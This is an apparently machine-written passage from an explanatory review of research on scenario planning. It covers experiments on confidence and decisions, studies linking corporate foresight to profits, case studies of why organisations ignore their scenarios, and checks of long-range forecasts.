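People asked for surprising numbers can be expected to give more extreme ones. The experiment did not test whether the wider ranges were better, and a range from nothing to a million pounds would contain almost any house price. The participants also worked from driving forces that someone else had chosen. At the port, the new wording might lead the team to imagine trade halving instead of falling by a tenth, but it would not lead them to add the rival port to the list of driving forces.

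As a workshop question, the proposal is easy to use and worth trying. It doesn't replace probabilities, because a board still has to decide how seriously to take an extreme scenario, and Tetlock's experts took vivid ones too seriously. Minimax regret doesn't prevent this mistake. In both subjects, participants who gave surprising values moved further up from the starting figure than down. If the port's team did the same, it might raise the payoff for the large expansion under high trade and lax rules from 140 to 160, while a shortage of berths kept the payoff for staging at 90. As with the giant expansion, the board would then switch from staging to the large expansion, this time because a facilitator had asked for "surprising" values instead of "plausible" ones.

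## Do scenarios change what people believe and decide?

Scenarios change people's opinions, and two experiments suggest that they lead people to prefer more flexible or robust plans. They do not reliably reduce overconfidence, and few researchers have tested whether people who use them make better decisions. In one experiment that tested this, scenarios made decisions worse. In another, they helped players of a business game abandon a failing strategy.

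These outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose one of the port's directors favours the large expansion before a scenario workshop. If she opposes it afterwards, her opinion has changed. If she still favours it but feels less sure, only her confidence has changed. If she now wants to build in stages, she has made a more flexible choice. None of this means that she has chosen better, because the large expansion may have been the right plan.

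### Less confident or more?

People asked for a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value usually give one that is too narrow. Two early experiments tested whether scenarios correct this overconfidence and got opposite results.

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker reported that after working with scenarios, MBA students gave wider ranges when estimating quantities. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, write that these quantities, such as profit margins and market shares, came from strategic problems the students had chosen. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, instead mention the number of medals at a coming Olympics. Both descriptions may be right, because Schoemaker ran two experiments on ranges.

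He suggested that scenarios offset one error with another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a detailed story about a collapse in market share seems more likely than it is. A student who finds the story convincing will widen her range to include the collapse, and if her first range was too narrow, the wider one may be more accurate.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

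Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges because he asked them twice, or because they guessed what he hoped to find. Phadnis and colleagues add that his students probably knew more about the quantities they were estimating.

The choice of measure probably matters most. Schoemaker measured the width of the ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured how confident people felt separately from how uncertain they thought the outcome was. In their study, the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty, but conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence. A person who has read two stories about crime in Chicago may feel better informed and still accept that the murder rate could take almost any value, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

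Neither experiment shows whether the students' beliefs became more accurate, and nobody can score the last of the fifty-year forecasts until the 2040s.

Later work gives Schoemaker little support. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues ran a similar experiment and did not reproduce his finding that writing stories widens the numerical ranges people give. They also count the workshops that Phadnis and colleagues studied as a failure to reproduce it. That is less convincing, because the experts in those workshops read finished scenarios rather than writing their own, and rated their confidence in yes-or-no recommendations rather than giving numerical ranges.

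### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

The most realistic evidence comes from those workshops, which were part of the American project Future Freight Flows. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* names the National Cooperative Highway Research Program as the sponsor. The project team built four scenarios from two axes and used them at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host wanted advice on real investments for the next 30 years and invited experts, including chief executives of haulage firms, transport managers at large companies, and government planners.

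Two to five days before the workshop, each expert completed an online questionnaire. For the state department and port workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as a highway or a rail line, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the types of organisation, and sent them a brochure describing it.

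At the workshop, the experts assigned to each scenario watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then answered the questionnaire again. Later, everybody saw all the scenarios, compared the votes, and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, before answering the questionnaire a third time.

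Between the first and last questionnaires, experts changed 189 of 343 judgments (55 per cent) at the state department and 198 of 285 (about 70 per cent) at the port. These figures don't measure how often experts reversed a recommendation, because a "change" included any shift in confidence, even if the recommendation stayed the same. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state's had four, so experts at the port had more ways to change their answers. At the state department, recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249, so experts reversed at least 25 judgments, or 7 per cent of the total.

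The study had no control group because the hosts wanted every expert's advice. Some people would have answered differently the second time even without seeing any scenarios, especially on a seven-level scale, so the scenarios did not cause every change.

Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. At the state department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgments before and 157 after. These figures don't show that participants' confidence "never wavered", as a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review states, because some experts may have become surer while others became less sure.

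The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect, because answering twice would not explain it. After working with a single scenario, experts at the port changed 288 of 404 judgments. When their group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgments became more favourable. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable.

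The votes and the second questionnaire came from the same people on the same day, though, and someone who had just used poker chips to vote for a rail line had a reason to keep recommending it. The result is also less certain than the article suggests. By its own figures, chance would produce differences this large a little less than 1 time in 100, not 1 in 1,000 as it reports, and even that calculation treats up to 15 judgments from one person as independent. The researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random, so a better test would compare how the different groups judged the same investment afterwards.

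Experts who had been most certain at the start changed about 36 per cent of their judgments after working with one scenario, while the others changed about 70 per cent. The scale accounts for part of this difference, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty cannot become more favourable.

### Do people choose more flexible plans?

In the third workshop, at the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ocean ports and border crossings. The four options ranged from paying for specific projects to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure and deciding later how to spend it. The experts chose specific projects, the least flexible option, 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. The second most flexible option accounted for most of the change, rising from 12 to 23 per cent.

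The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, and the experts had just spent a day considering how different the future might be, so some may have given the answer the organisers seemed to want. But *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) provides some independent support for the result. In that study, participants who used scenarios to choose a fisheries strategy picked a robust one more often than those who used forecasts.

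Flexibility also has a disadvantage, as staging did at the container port when trade was high. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts still chose specific projects half the time because American roads and bridges were in poor condition and seemed to them to need money immediately. If that was right, the experts who moved towards flexibility may have been recommending delays to urgent repairs.

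### When scenarios come with a forecast

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal tested decisions against a known right answer. They showed 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many of each product to make, up to 750 in total.

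The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around a fixed average of 125, so 125 was the right forecast for every product. They randomly assigned students to three groups. One group saw only the past demand. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic paragraph about each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

| Group | Average error of forecast | Average chance of meeting all demand | Expected total sales |
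|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9 per cent | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2 per cent | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6 per cent | 643 |

Students who read scenarios made worse forecasts and production decisions. The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. All three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied, and only six of the 408 estimates implied too much variation. A later conference presentation, *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), lists reduced overconfidence among the findings of this experiment, but the article reports no such effect.

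The damage seems to have come from how students combined the scenarios with the graph. People tend to give too much weight to the latest figure, even when it is only noise. For the steadier products, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units among students without scenarios and about 15 among those with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students believed the scenario that matched the latest movement and dismissed the other.

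This experiment is a warning against assuming that people shown two opposing scenarios will consider both. A port board that meets after a record year for traffic, for example, may find the high-trade stories convincing and the others far-fetched. The experiment doesn't show whether scenarios can improve forecasts, because demand was random and nothing in the paragraphs could help anybody predict it. A paragraph about next week's phone sales is also very different from a story about the next twenty years.

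The students did not notice the harm. On average, they rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. Testimonials from satisfied participants, which are common in this field, are therefore poor evidence that scenarios helped them.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), by a larger team that included the same three researchers, reports two related experiments in which people judged what a best-case or worst-case scenario would mean for product demand or a stock-market index. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts for their own and were more confident in them. Planners intend each scenario to describe a separate world, so the figures for one should not depend on whether someone has read another. At the port, directors who had just read about booming trade might put the loss from the large expansion under low trade and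 strict rules at 80 instead of 60. The expansion's greatest regret would also rise by 20, although the directors would have learned nothing new about low trade.

In many companies, managers adjust a computer's forecasts by hand. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013), participants received model forecasts with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Those who had scenarios made smaller adjustments. Whether this helps depends on how good the model's forecast is. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios also raised participants' confidence.

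Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin presented a follow-up in 2020 in which 118 people each read either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios, worded mildly or strongly. Both the outlook and the strength of the wording affected their forecasts. In the earlier study, strength had made no significant difference to the Bilkent students, who read both kinds of scenario. The 118 participants then formed 59 pairs, each with one person who had read optimistic scenarios and one who had read pessimistic ones, and agreed on joint forecasts. The effect of strongly worded optimistic scenarios on these forecasts depended on how strongly the partner's pessimistic scenarios were worded. A facilitator who lets one group write in more dramatic language than another may therefore be influencing the result.

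*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of research on the subject, concludes that people like receiving scenarios, but that the benefits for forecasting performance are "only circumstantial".

### Do people choose better?

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, report a more favourable result. They found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. For example, a port director might approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "cuts 400 of 600". They randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, a partial one or a control group.

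This is an improvement in reasoning, because the wording should not affect the choice. They also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves, and the Bilkent students thought well of scenarios that had misled them.

Self-reports are an even bigger problem in a study of decision-making style. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) gave 170 people from ten American organisations a questionnaire before and after a scenario project. On a five-point scale, the average score for a rational style fell from 3.78 to 2.71, while that for an intuitive style rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Participants also became more inclined to seek advice and less inclined to put decisions off or make them on impulse. In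 a comparison group of 44 non-participants, the only significant change was a rise in putting decisions off.

Bodin and colleagues had predicted these changes and welcome them. But the questions about rational style include whether people double-check their sources and make decisions in a logical, systematic way, so a real drop that large after two or three workshops would be a serious concern for employers. More likely, people who had just spent days imagining futures described themselves in a way that fit the exercise. The comparison group consisted of people who were willing to answer twice, and it started with a much lower rational score, 2.97. The researchers also ran the workshops themselves.

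The best evidence that scenarios improve choices comes from a game. Managers tend to stick with strategies that worked in the past, a habit known as strategic persistence. In an experiment that Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues describe, Pino Audia and two colleagues (2000) gave participants the same task but told some that the company had done well and others that it had done badly. Those told it had done well were less willing to change strategy when the business environment changed.

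In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios weaken the habit of sticking with an existing strategy. Participants ran a simulated business over many rounds and had to change strategy at some point to succeed. Those who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to switch to the winning strategy. Scenarios worked indirectly, by making participants believe in a new strategy. This suggests that managers need to believe in a new strategy as well as see that the old one is failing. The finding fits Wack's experience with the 1971 scenarios, when Shell's managers could see nothing to do in response.

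The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. Those players presumably had the most reason to persist with it, and so most needed the help. The transport experts who were most certain also changed least, and Tetlock's hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theories. The pattern is believable because it appears in three very different studies, though the limit of the scale explains part of it among the transport experts.

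In this game, switching was always the right decision, so an exercise that made players keener on any new strategy would have improved their results even if it taught them nothing about when to switch. To distinguish good judgment from a taste for change, Healey and Hodgkinson would need a second version in which the old strategy continues to work. If players who used scenarios also switched in that version, the exercise would have made them more willing to change but no better at judging when to do so. Directors at the container port might similarly give up a profitable trade after reading a persuasive story about its decline.

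### Can an experiment test a group process that takes months?

Many planners doubt that any of these experiments apply to their work. A full scenario planning exercise takes months of argument among people who have to live with the result. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that laboratories remove the complexity that determines how organisations respond. George Cairns, who co-wrote the textbook version of the two-by-two procedure, questioned in 2021 whether everyone in the field accepts that looking for relationships between variables is the scientific approach. On this view, the benefit comes from the whole process, so a researcher who isolates one step will miss it.

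Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues accept that scenario planning as a whole can do more than its parts, but deny that this rules out experiments. They compare it to treating an illness with both social and biological causes. Doctors may expect a drug and a social treatment to work best together, but they still test each one separately before testing the combination. Derbyshire and colleagues also think that an experiment can show what effect an exercise has, while a case study can trace how that effect came about. Audia and his colleagues did both, studying company records before they ran their experiment.

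The existing experiments force readers to choose between realism and control.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | None | Confidence, as width of ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 students | Students who read no scenario | Confidence and uncertainty |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 management students | Random control group | Framing bias, self-rated decisions |
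| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport executives and planners | None | Opinion, confidence, flexible choice |
| Bodin and colleagues | 170 staff and managers | 44 volunteers | Self-described style |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 68 business students | Random group without scenarios | Confidence, better choice |
| Healey and Hodgkinson | Players of a business game | Players without scenarios | Belief in a new strategy, better choice |

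Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues say that no experiment on scenario planning has met the highest standard, which is to choose participants at random from the people who normally do this work and then assign them to groups at random. They doubt that any experiment could, because if half of a company's executives wrote scenarios and the other half did not, the two halves would talk to each other. They still want many more experiments, including online ones that test a single step of the process.

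They argue that scenario exercises vary so much that researchers should not expect an experiment to give the same result twice, and they cite the view that a study with a new design cannot "fail to replicate" an old one. The weakness of this defence is that a believer in scenario planning could use it to explain away any disappointing result as a difference in context. They try to prevent that by adding that a genuine effect should appear more often than not, and by treating their own failure to find Schoemaker's effect as evidence against it. That rule is sensible, but it needs many experiments, and so far there are only a few on each outcome.

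The sceptics' argument also has an implication that many practitioners would not like. If the benefit comes from months of work together, clients should not expect much from the three-day workshops that Napier Collyns complained about, or from finished scenarios that they download. A laboratory experiment in which students read scenarios is a reasonable imitation of what happens when clients only read them. The freight workshops were real exercises, and they lasted a day because the agencies' own exercise took that long.

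People mostly publish case studies in which scenario planning succeeded. MIT Sloan Management Review retells the story of a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, then reduced their dependence on the company, and the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. The story is plausible, but nobody has counted the credit unions that wrote similar scenarios and did nothing. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes such accounts as extremely weak evidence and proposes careful study of cases in which scenario planning failed.

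Experiments can test planners' narrower claims about how individuals think, such as that two opposing stories reduce overconfidence, but they cannot settle whether an organisation benefits from scenario planning over ten years. The results on overconfidence are mostly unfavourable. It would be unreasonable to dismiss them because the participants were students while accepting Schoemaker's result, which also came from students.

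Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues propose running the same exercise in several real companies and looking for effects that recur. They think a research council would be willing to fund this work. Such a study could also check how long the effects last. Phadnis and colleagues asked their final questions on the day of the workshop, so they do not know how many of the experts still held their new opinions a month later. Those experts also would not have to answer for their recommendations.

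## Do organisations that use scenarios do better, and why do some ignore them?

Two studies found better financial results at companies that used scenarios, or whose foresight suited their industry, but neither shows that the planning caused them. Researchers have learned more about why some organisations ignore their scenarios. Managers tend to avoid a threatening scenario when they see no acceptable alternative to their current strategy, and a determined chief executive can disregard everyone else's doubts. Many companies write scenarios mainly because investors or regulators expect them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether those scenarios affected any decision.

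### Foresight and profits

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. Profits could instead lead to scenario planning, because a profitable company can afford planners and a struggling one may cut their jobs first. Good management could also lead to both.

Rohrbeck and Kum tried to avoid this problem in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018) by measuring foresight first and profits seven years later. In autumn 2008, managers at 83 large European companies answered questions about how their company looked for and responded to change, and how complex and volatile its environment was. The researchers turned the answers into two scores from 1 to 4, one for the foresight a company had and one for the foresight it needed. They called a company "vigilant" if the scores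 matched, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had too little foresight, and "neurotic" if it had more than it needed.

In 2015 profitability averaged 16 per cent at the vigilant companies, compared with 12 per cent for all the companies. It averaged about 10 per cent at the vulnerable and neurotic ones and about 9 per cent at those in danger. Among the 42 listed companies, market value had grown by 75 per cent at the vigilant ones and 25 per cent overall. The World Economic Forum (2023) writes that the researchers "were able to measure the impact of corporate foresight on firm performance".

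That claim is too strong. Scenarios don't appear in any of the questions, so a company could be vigilant without ever writing one, or even while doing little foresight of any kind. About 30 of the 83 companies were vigilant, but only 24 companies reached either of the two highest levels of foresight. At least six vigilant companies therefore had a low score that happened to match a low need.

The need score is also a problem because managers' answers about recent major changes raised it, making their companies more likely to count as vulnerable. If those changes were still hurting a company in 2015, its profits would be low whatever its planners had done. A fairer test would compare companies with the same need but different amounts of foresight.

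Rohrbeck and Kum found that in 2008 the best performers in each industry were less well prepared than the worst, which is evidence against the idea that companies practise foresight because their success lets them afford it. But companies often recover from an unusually bad period without doing anything special (regression to the mean). Over the seven years, 40 per cent of the vigilant companies moved up a performance group, against 9 per cent of the others, but the vigilant companies had probably started with more room to rise. Share prices also crashed in 2008, so the companies that had fallen furthest had the most value to regain. Regression to the mean does not easily explain why the vigilant companies ended up more profitable than the rest, since on its own it would only have let them catch up.

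The groups were small, though. Vigilant companies made up 63 per cent of the top performers in 2015 and 24 per cent of the worst. The published figures imply that the top group had 16 companies, ten of them vigilant. The researchers counted any difference above 15 per cent as significant instead of using a statistical test. In a group of 16, three companies are enough to produce a difference that large.

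The researchers could also find profit data for only 70 of the original 83 companies. If some of the missing 13 had failed or been taken over, the results describe survivors, and nobody knows how many of the failures had been vigilant. The follow-up case studies have a similar weakness, because the researchers chose companies that had followed the predicted pattern. One, a supplier of graphite electrodes, fell from the top group to the bottom after failing to see that its main product would become a commodity. They left out the one vigilant company that lost ground, which might have been more informative.

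There is little other evidence of this kind. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, found too few large studies to combine results statistically. Some researchers measure opinions instead. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* notes that no research supports the common claim that scenarios make organisations more agile, but it measures how agile people think their organisation is.

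### Why one team resisted and another acted

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe their largely unsuccessful work with a company they call Beta Co. Its nine senior managers knew that new technology threatened the main product. One said that without a change "in 10 years from now we won't be here", but another saw "no real rush to adapt", and several thought the decision belonged to the board.

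The researchers explain this with a theory that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. People facing a hard choice consider whether carrying on is dangerous, whether changing is dangerous, whether they can hope for something better, and whether they have time to look for it. If both courses seem dangerous and nothing better seems possible, they relieve the stress by avoiding the decision. They put it off, pass it to someone else, or exaggerate the merits of what they already do. If they have hope and enough time, they search carefully for a better option.

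The scenarios made matters worse at Beta Co. They showed that new technologies would eventually replace the main product, and none of the strategies the managers devised did well in every scenario. The company carried on as before. Hodgkinson and Wright add that the chief executive's behaviour strengthened the team's avoidance.

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compared this failure with a success at a Glasgow whisky bottler that depended on two brands and wanted to grow by 25 per cent. Its managers took pride in accepting orders at short notice. In the workshops, an outsider questioned how the business created value, and one manager said that this had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". The team realised that short-notice orders forced the bottler to keep changing its production schedule, and that it was paying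 to hold large stocks of bottles and labels. It was carrying risks that belonged to its customers and suppliers. The managers proposed that the bottler should run the supply chain for its parent group. About eighteen months later, a director said that it was doing so.

The researchers had interviewed both teams before the workshops, using the same seven questions. They sorted the relevant remarks into categories taken from Janis and Mann.

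| What the remark expressed | Beta Co | Whisky bottler |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is a serious risk | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping it is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
| Changing it is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| A better strategy is a realistic hope | 0% | 10% |
| A better strategy is not a realistic hope | 16% | 1% |
| Delay, passing the decision on, or exaggerating the merits of the current strategy | 33% | 13% |
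| Poor use of information or poor planning | 29% | 13% |

The bottler's managers mentioned the dangers of their strategy more often than Beta Co's did, so awareness of danger did not hold Beta Co back. The bigger difference was that the bottler's managers did not feel trapped. This fits the business game, in which players changed strategy once they believed in a new one.

Wright and colleagues suggest using such interviews to judge in advance whether a team is ready for scenarios. They admit that two cases can only help to build a theory, since the companies also differed in leadership, skills and power over their markets. They also already knew how each project had ended when they sorted the remarks. Researchers could test the idea properly at little cost by classifying the interviews before each workshop, predicting which teams will act, and later counting how often the predictions were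 right.

Another, simpler explanation is that the bottler had a good option and Beta Co did not. If Beta Co's alternatives were all worse, carrying on may have been sensible as well as comfortable. The researchers count a project as a success when managers openly reconsider their strategy, and do not report whether the bottler's profits improved.

### When only the chief executive disagrees

In a second failure, most of the directors already had the doubts that the scenarios raised. O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, describe a maker of electronic engine controls that planned to raise its capacity from about 20,000 units a year to as many as 100,000. The expansion was the largest investment in the company's thirty-year history, and the parent group was selling its most profitable division partly to pay for it. The plan relied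 on one customer, which had already cut its forecast from 5,000 units a month to 2,700.

In August 2005 the researchers began a project to help the directors decide how far to expand. They interviewed six directors, and all but the chief executive thought the expansion was risky. The researchers then sent all six a 22-page report of anonymous remarks, expecting it to start a debate, but four directors dropped out, including the chief executive. The strategy director and the chief technology officer helped to finish four scenarios, which showed that the expansion was fragile and that other options were better.

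The project changed nothing. By early 2006 two of the doubters had left and the company had demoted two others. The customer then refused to sign a contract and stopped ordering for a time. The company halted the expansion after losing about $7 million in equipment deposits, and the chief executive resigned.

O'Keefe and Wright find delay, blame and exaggeration in these interviews too, but avoidance explains less here than at Beta Co. The directors could see that they had the option of expanding less. But they had good reason to fear for their jobs, and in a group of six an anonymous remark may not stay anonymous for long. They also learned little from the scenarios, because the customer's changing forecasts had been a warning for months.

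The researchers wonder whether they should have kept the interview report to themselves and gone straight to building scenarios, so that the directors could develop a common view gradually, though they do not claim this would have worked. They also have "no clear answer" to whether they could have predicted the reaction, which casts some doubt on the idea of using interviews to screen clients.

### Rejected at NASA, then partly adopted

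In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages American human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. Planners chose a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the centre's leadership. The team wrote three scenarios. In the first, the centre concentrated on managing programmes; in the second, on excellent operations; and in the third, on acting as an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and other countries.

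According to a 2026 study by González and Heracleous, summarised by Chermack and colleagues, many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and assumed that Johnson would remain dominant. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, organised around destinations in space, as the centre's strategies had always been. But the idea of an integrator survived. Over the following years the centre formed alliances with industry, created the post of chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary.

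The study is an autoethnography, in which a researcher analyses events from his or her own experience, and it draws on more than thirty years inside NASA. An insider can report details that few outsiders could learn, such as who objected at the retreat, what they said, and which ideas came up again in later meetings. A researcher who stopped watching in 2006 would have recorded a complete failure.

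An insider's account is much weaker evidence that the scenarios caused the later changes. The Johnson Space Center would have needed to work with private companies even without the scenarios. In August 2006 NASA signed agreements with two companies to develop private cargo spacecraft, under a programme that Johnson managed, and in 2020 SpaceX flew astronauts to the space station. People who took part may also remember the ideas that came true more clearly than the ones that did not.

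It is hard to show that a scenario exercise failed if its effects are allowed many years to appear, because almost any later partnership can count as a result. Documents from the time would help, especially if they cited the scenarios as a reason for a decision. It would also help to interview the leaders who rejected the scenarios and ask what changed their minds.

### Scenarios written for investors

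Managers at Beta Co and NASA argued about what their scenarios meant, but companies that write scenarios for their annual reports may have no decision in mind. In a 2026 study that Chermack and colleagues also summarise, Wade and colleagues examined climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies from six sectors exposed to climate change. Many treated the work as "box-ticking". Most gave few details of their methods or assumptions, and the links to decisions were often vague. Only some could point to a change in investment, business model or risk management.

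The companies also used different temperatures, data and assumptions, so an investor could not easily compare their results. This also lets a company pick the futures that suit it. Some hired consultants to do the analysis, so their own managers may have learned little from it.

Scenarios about nature are newer. The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) advises companies on reporting how they depend on and affect the natural world. For *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice*, Ciftci and Pollard (2026) collected 478 reports that companies and financial institutions published under the TNFD framework between March 2022 and June 2026. They found nature scenarios in 127, or 27 per cent, and examined 29 of the stronger ones in detail.

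Many of the organisations started from the TNFD's two-by-two matrix. One axis is how far nature's services, such as clean water and pollination, decline, and the other is how well market forces and other pressures, such as policy, are aligned. Companies typically picked two of the four scenarios. This keeps the work manageable but lets a company leave out the scenario in which its strategy fails. At the container port, dropping one scenario changed the decision.

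Many reports extended existing climate scenarios and so risked missing dangers such as pollution or the loss of pollinators. Too many also repeated the company's existing goals. For instance, a promise not to buy from deforested land may stop suppliers from doing damage, but it does not prepare a company for ecological changes that vary from place to place.

Ciftci and Pollard found that companies did not always connect their scenarios clearly to management decisions. Because Ciftci and Pollard had picked the stronger reports, the other 98 are unlikely to be better on average. They partly blame the newness of the practice. That explanation is reasonable for nature scenarios but weaker for climate scenarios, since companies have had detailed guidance on those since 2017.

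Both studies are limited by their reliance on public reports, which contain only what companies chose to disclose. A mining company that dropped a project after a scenario exercise might not want its competitors to know why. Researchers would need board papers or interviews to tell whether a company made a decision privately or made none. Investors, however, cannot rely on a link between scenarios and decisions if companies do not disclose it.

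### Proposals for getting scenarios used

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and concluded that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy. The scenarios may contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, have no established role in the organisation, or ignore the institutions around it. The three failed or resisted projects fit parts of this list. The directors of the engine-controls company did not back the work, and Johnson's leaders had not written the scenarios they rejected.

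Most proposals are meant to fix one of these problems. Wade and colleagues give managers six questions to settle, about the scenarios' purpose, the people involved, the methods, the use of numbers, the assumptions, and how the results will be used in decisions. If companies had to answer the last question publicly, many would reveal that their scenario work is a box-ticking exercise. Ciftci and Pollard want companies to start with scenarios instead of adding them to existing plans, and they identify a lack of in-house skill as a critical gap.

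Smit and Moraitis, in the same 2026 collection as the NASA study, link scenarios directly to an investment. In what they call "option games", they put a value on being able to wait or build in stages, then consider how competitors would respond. They apply the method to an airport expansion and a mining company's acquisitions. The port's calculation treated the payoff from waiting as fixed within each scenario, whereas an option game would let it vary with what a rival does. If the port waits, a rival across the border may build first and take the traffic, while an early commitment might persuade the rival not to build. A board would find the result easier to use than a story, but it would depend on guesses about the rival as well as about trade.

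Another proposal is for organisations to plan together. The World Economic Forum describes research on Brexit uncertainty in which joint scenario planning seemed to help participants notice things they would have missed separately. They also came to believe that together they could influence matters each had thought beyond its control, though this belief doesn't show that they could. Joint planning might have helped Beta Co if an outside partner had offered a way out of its dilemma.

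Researchers have hardly tested whether any of these changes makes scenarios more useful. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but offers little robust evidence for the features it recommends. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* suggests learning from medicine, where researchers have similar difficulty showing that a treatment caused a recovery.

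Researchers could use Australia's compulsory climate reporting to test whether requiring companies to write scenarios changes their investments. The rules are being introduced in stages, starting with the largest companies, so researchers could compare companies just above a size threshold with those just below it, before and after the rules take effect. The rules also require other disclosures, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of scenarios. But if investment did not change, it would be hard to argue that compulsory scenarios were improving companies' decisions.

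## How have long-range scenarios and forecasts compared with what happened?

Most checks of forecasts made decades ahead have found that fewer than half came true. Forecasters have done better on computers and nuclear weapons than on the economy and national borders. There is less evidence on scenarios, because planners do not offer them as predictions and researchers have mostly graded single statements rather than whole sets of scenarios.

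### Judging a scenario set after the fact

A fair test of a scenario set is whether one of its scenarios came close to the outcome, and whether the range was narrow enough that they could all have missed it. Suppose one team at the container port writes scenarios in which traffic in twenty years is anywhere from a third of today's level to four times as much. One of them will almost certainly come close, but the board could use the set to justify any of its options. A second team's scenarios run from 1.5 to 2 times today's traffic, which gives the board a reason to build. If traffic then grows by 80 per cent, both sets contain the outcome, but only the second deserves much credit, because its scenarios could easily all have been wrong.

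To measure how narrow a set of scenarios is, someone has to write down in advance what would count as a match for each scenario, then estimate how many of the futures that seemed possible at the time would match at least one. Polyscene's back-test could be compared with chance because the program named particular pairs of countries, but loosely worded stories can't be compared this way. Judges should also compare the set with a simple alternative, such as a continuation of the past trend, and check whether the scenario that matched had the right cause. Shell's January 1973 scenarios got the direction of oil prices right but the level wrong.

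These tests can undervalue a scenario that serves as a warning. If the port's managers read a scenario in which a rival takes customers, and they keep those customers by cutting charges, the scenario will look wrong because they acted on it. Planners can reasonably use that defence if they can point to the action that changed the outcome.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) contains scenarios, but the easiest part to check is a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a scale that Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. It ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?"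 About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

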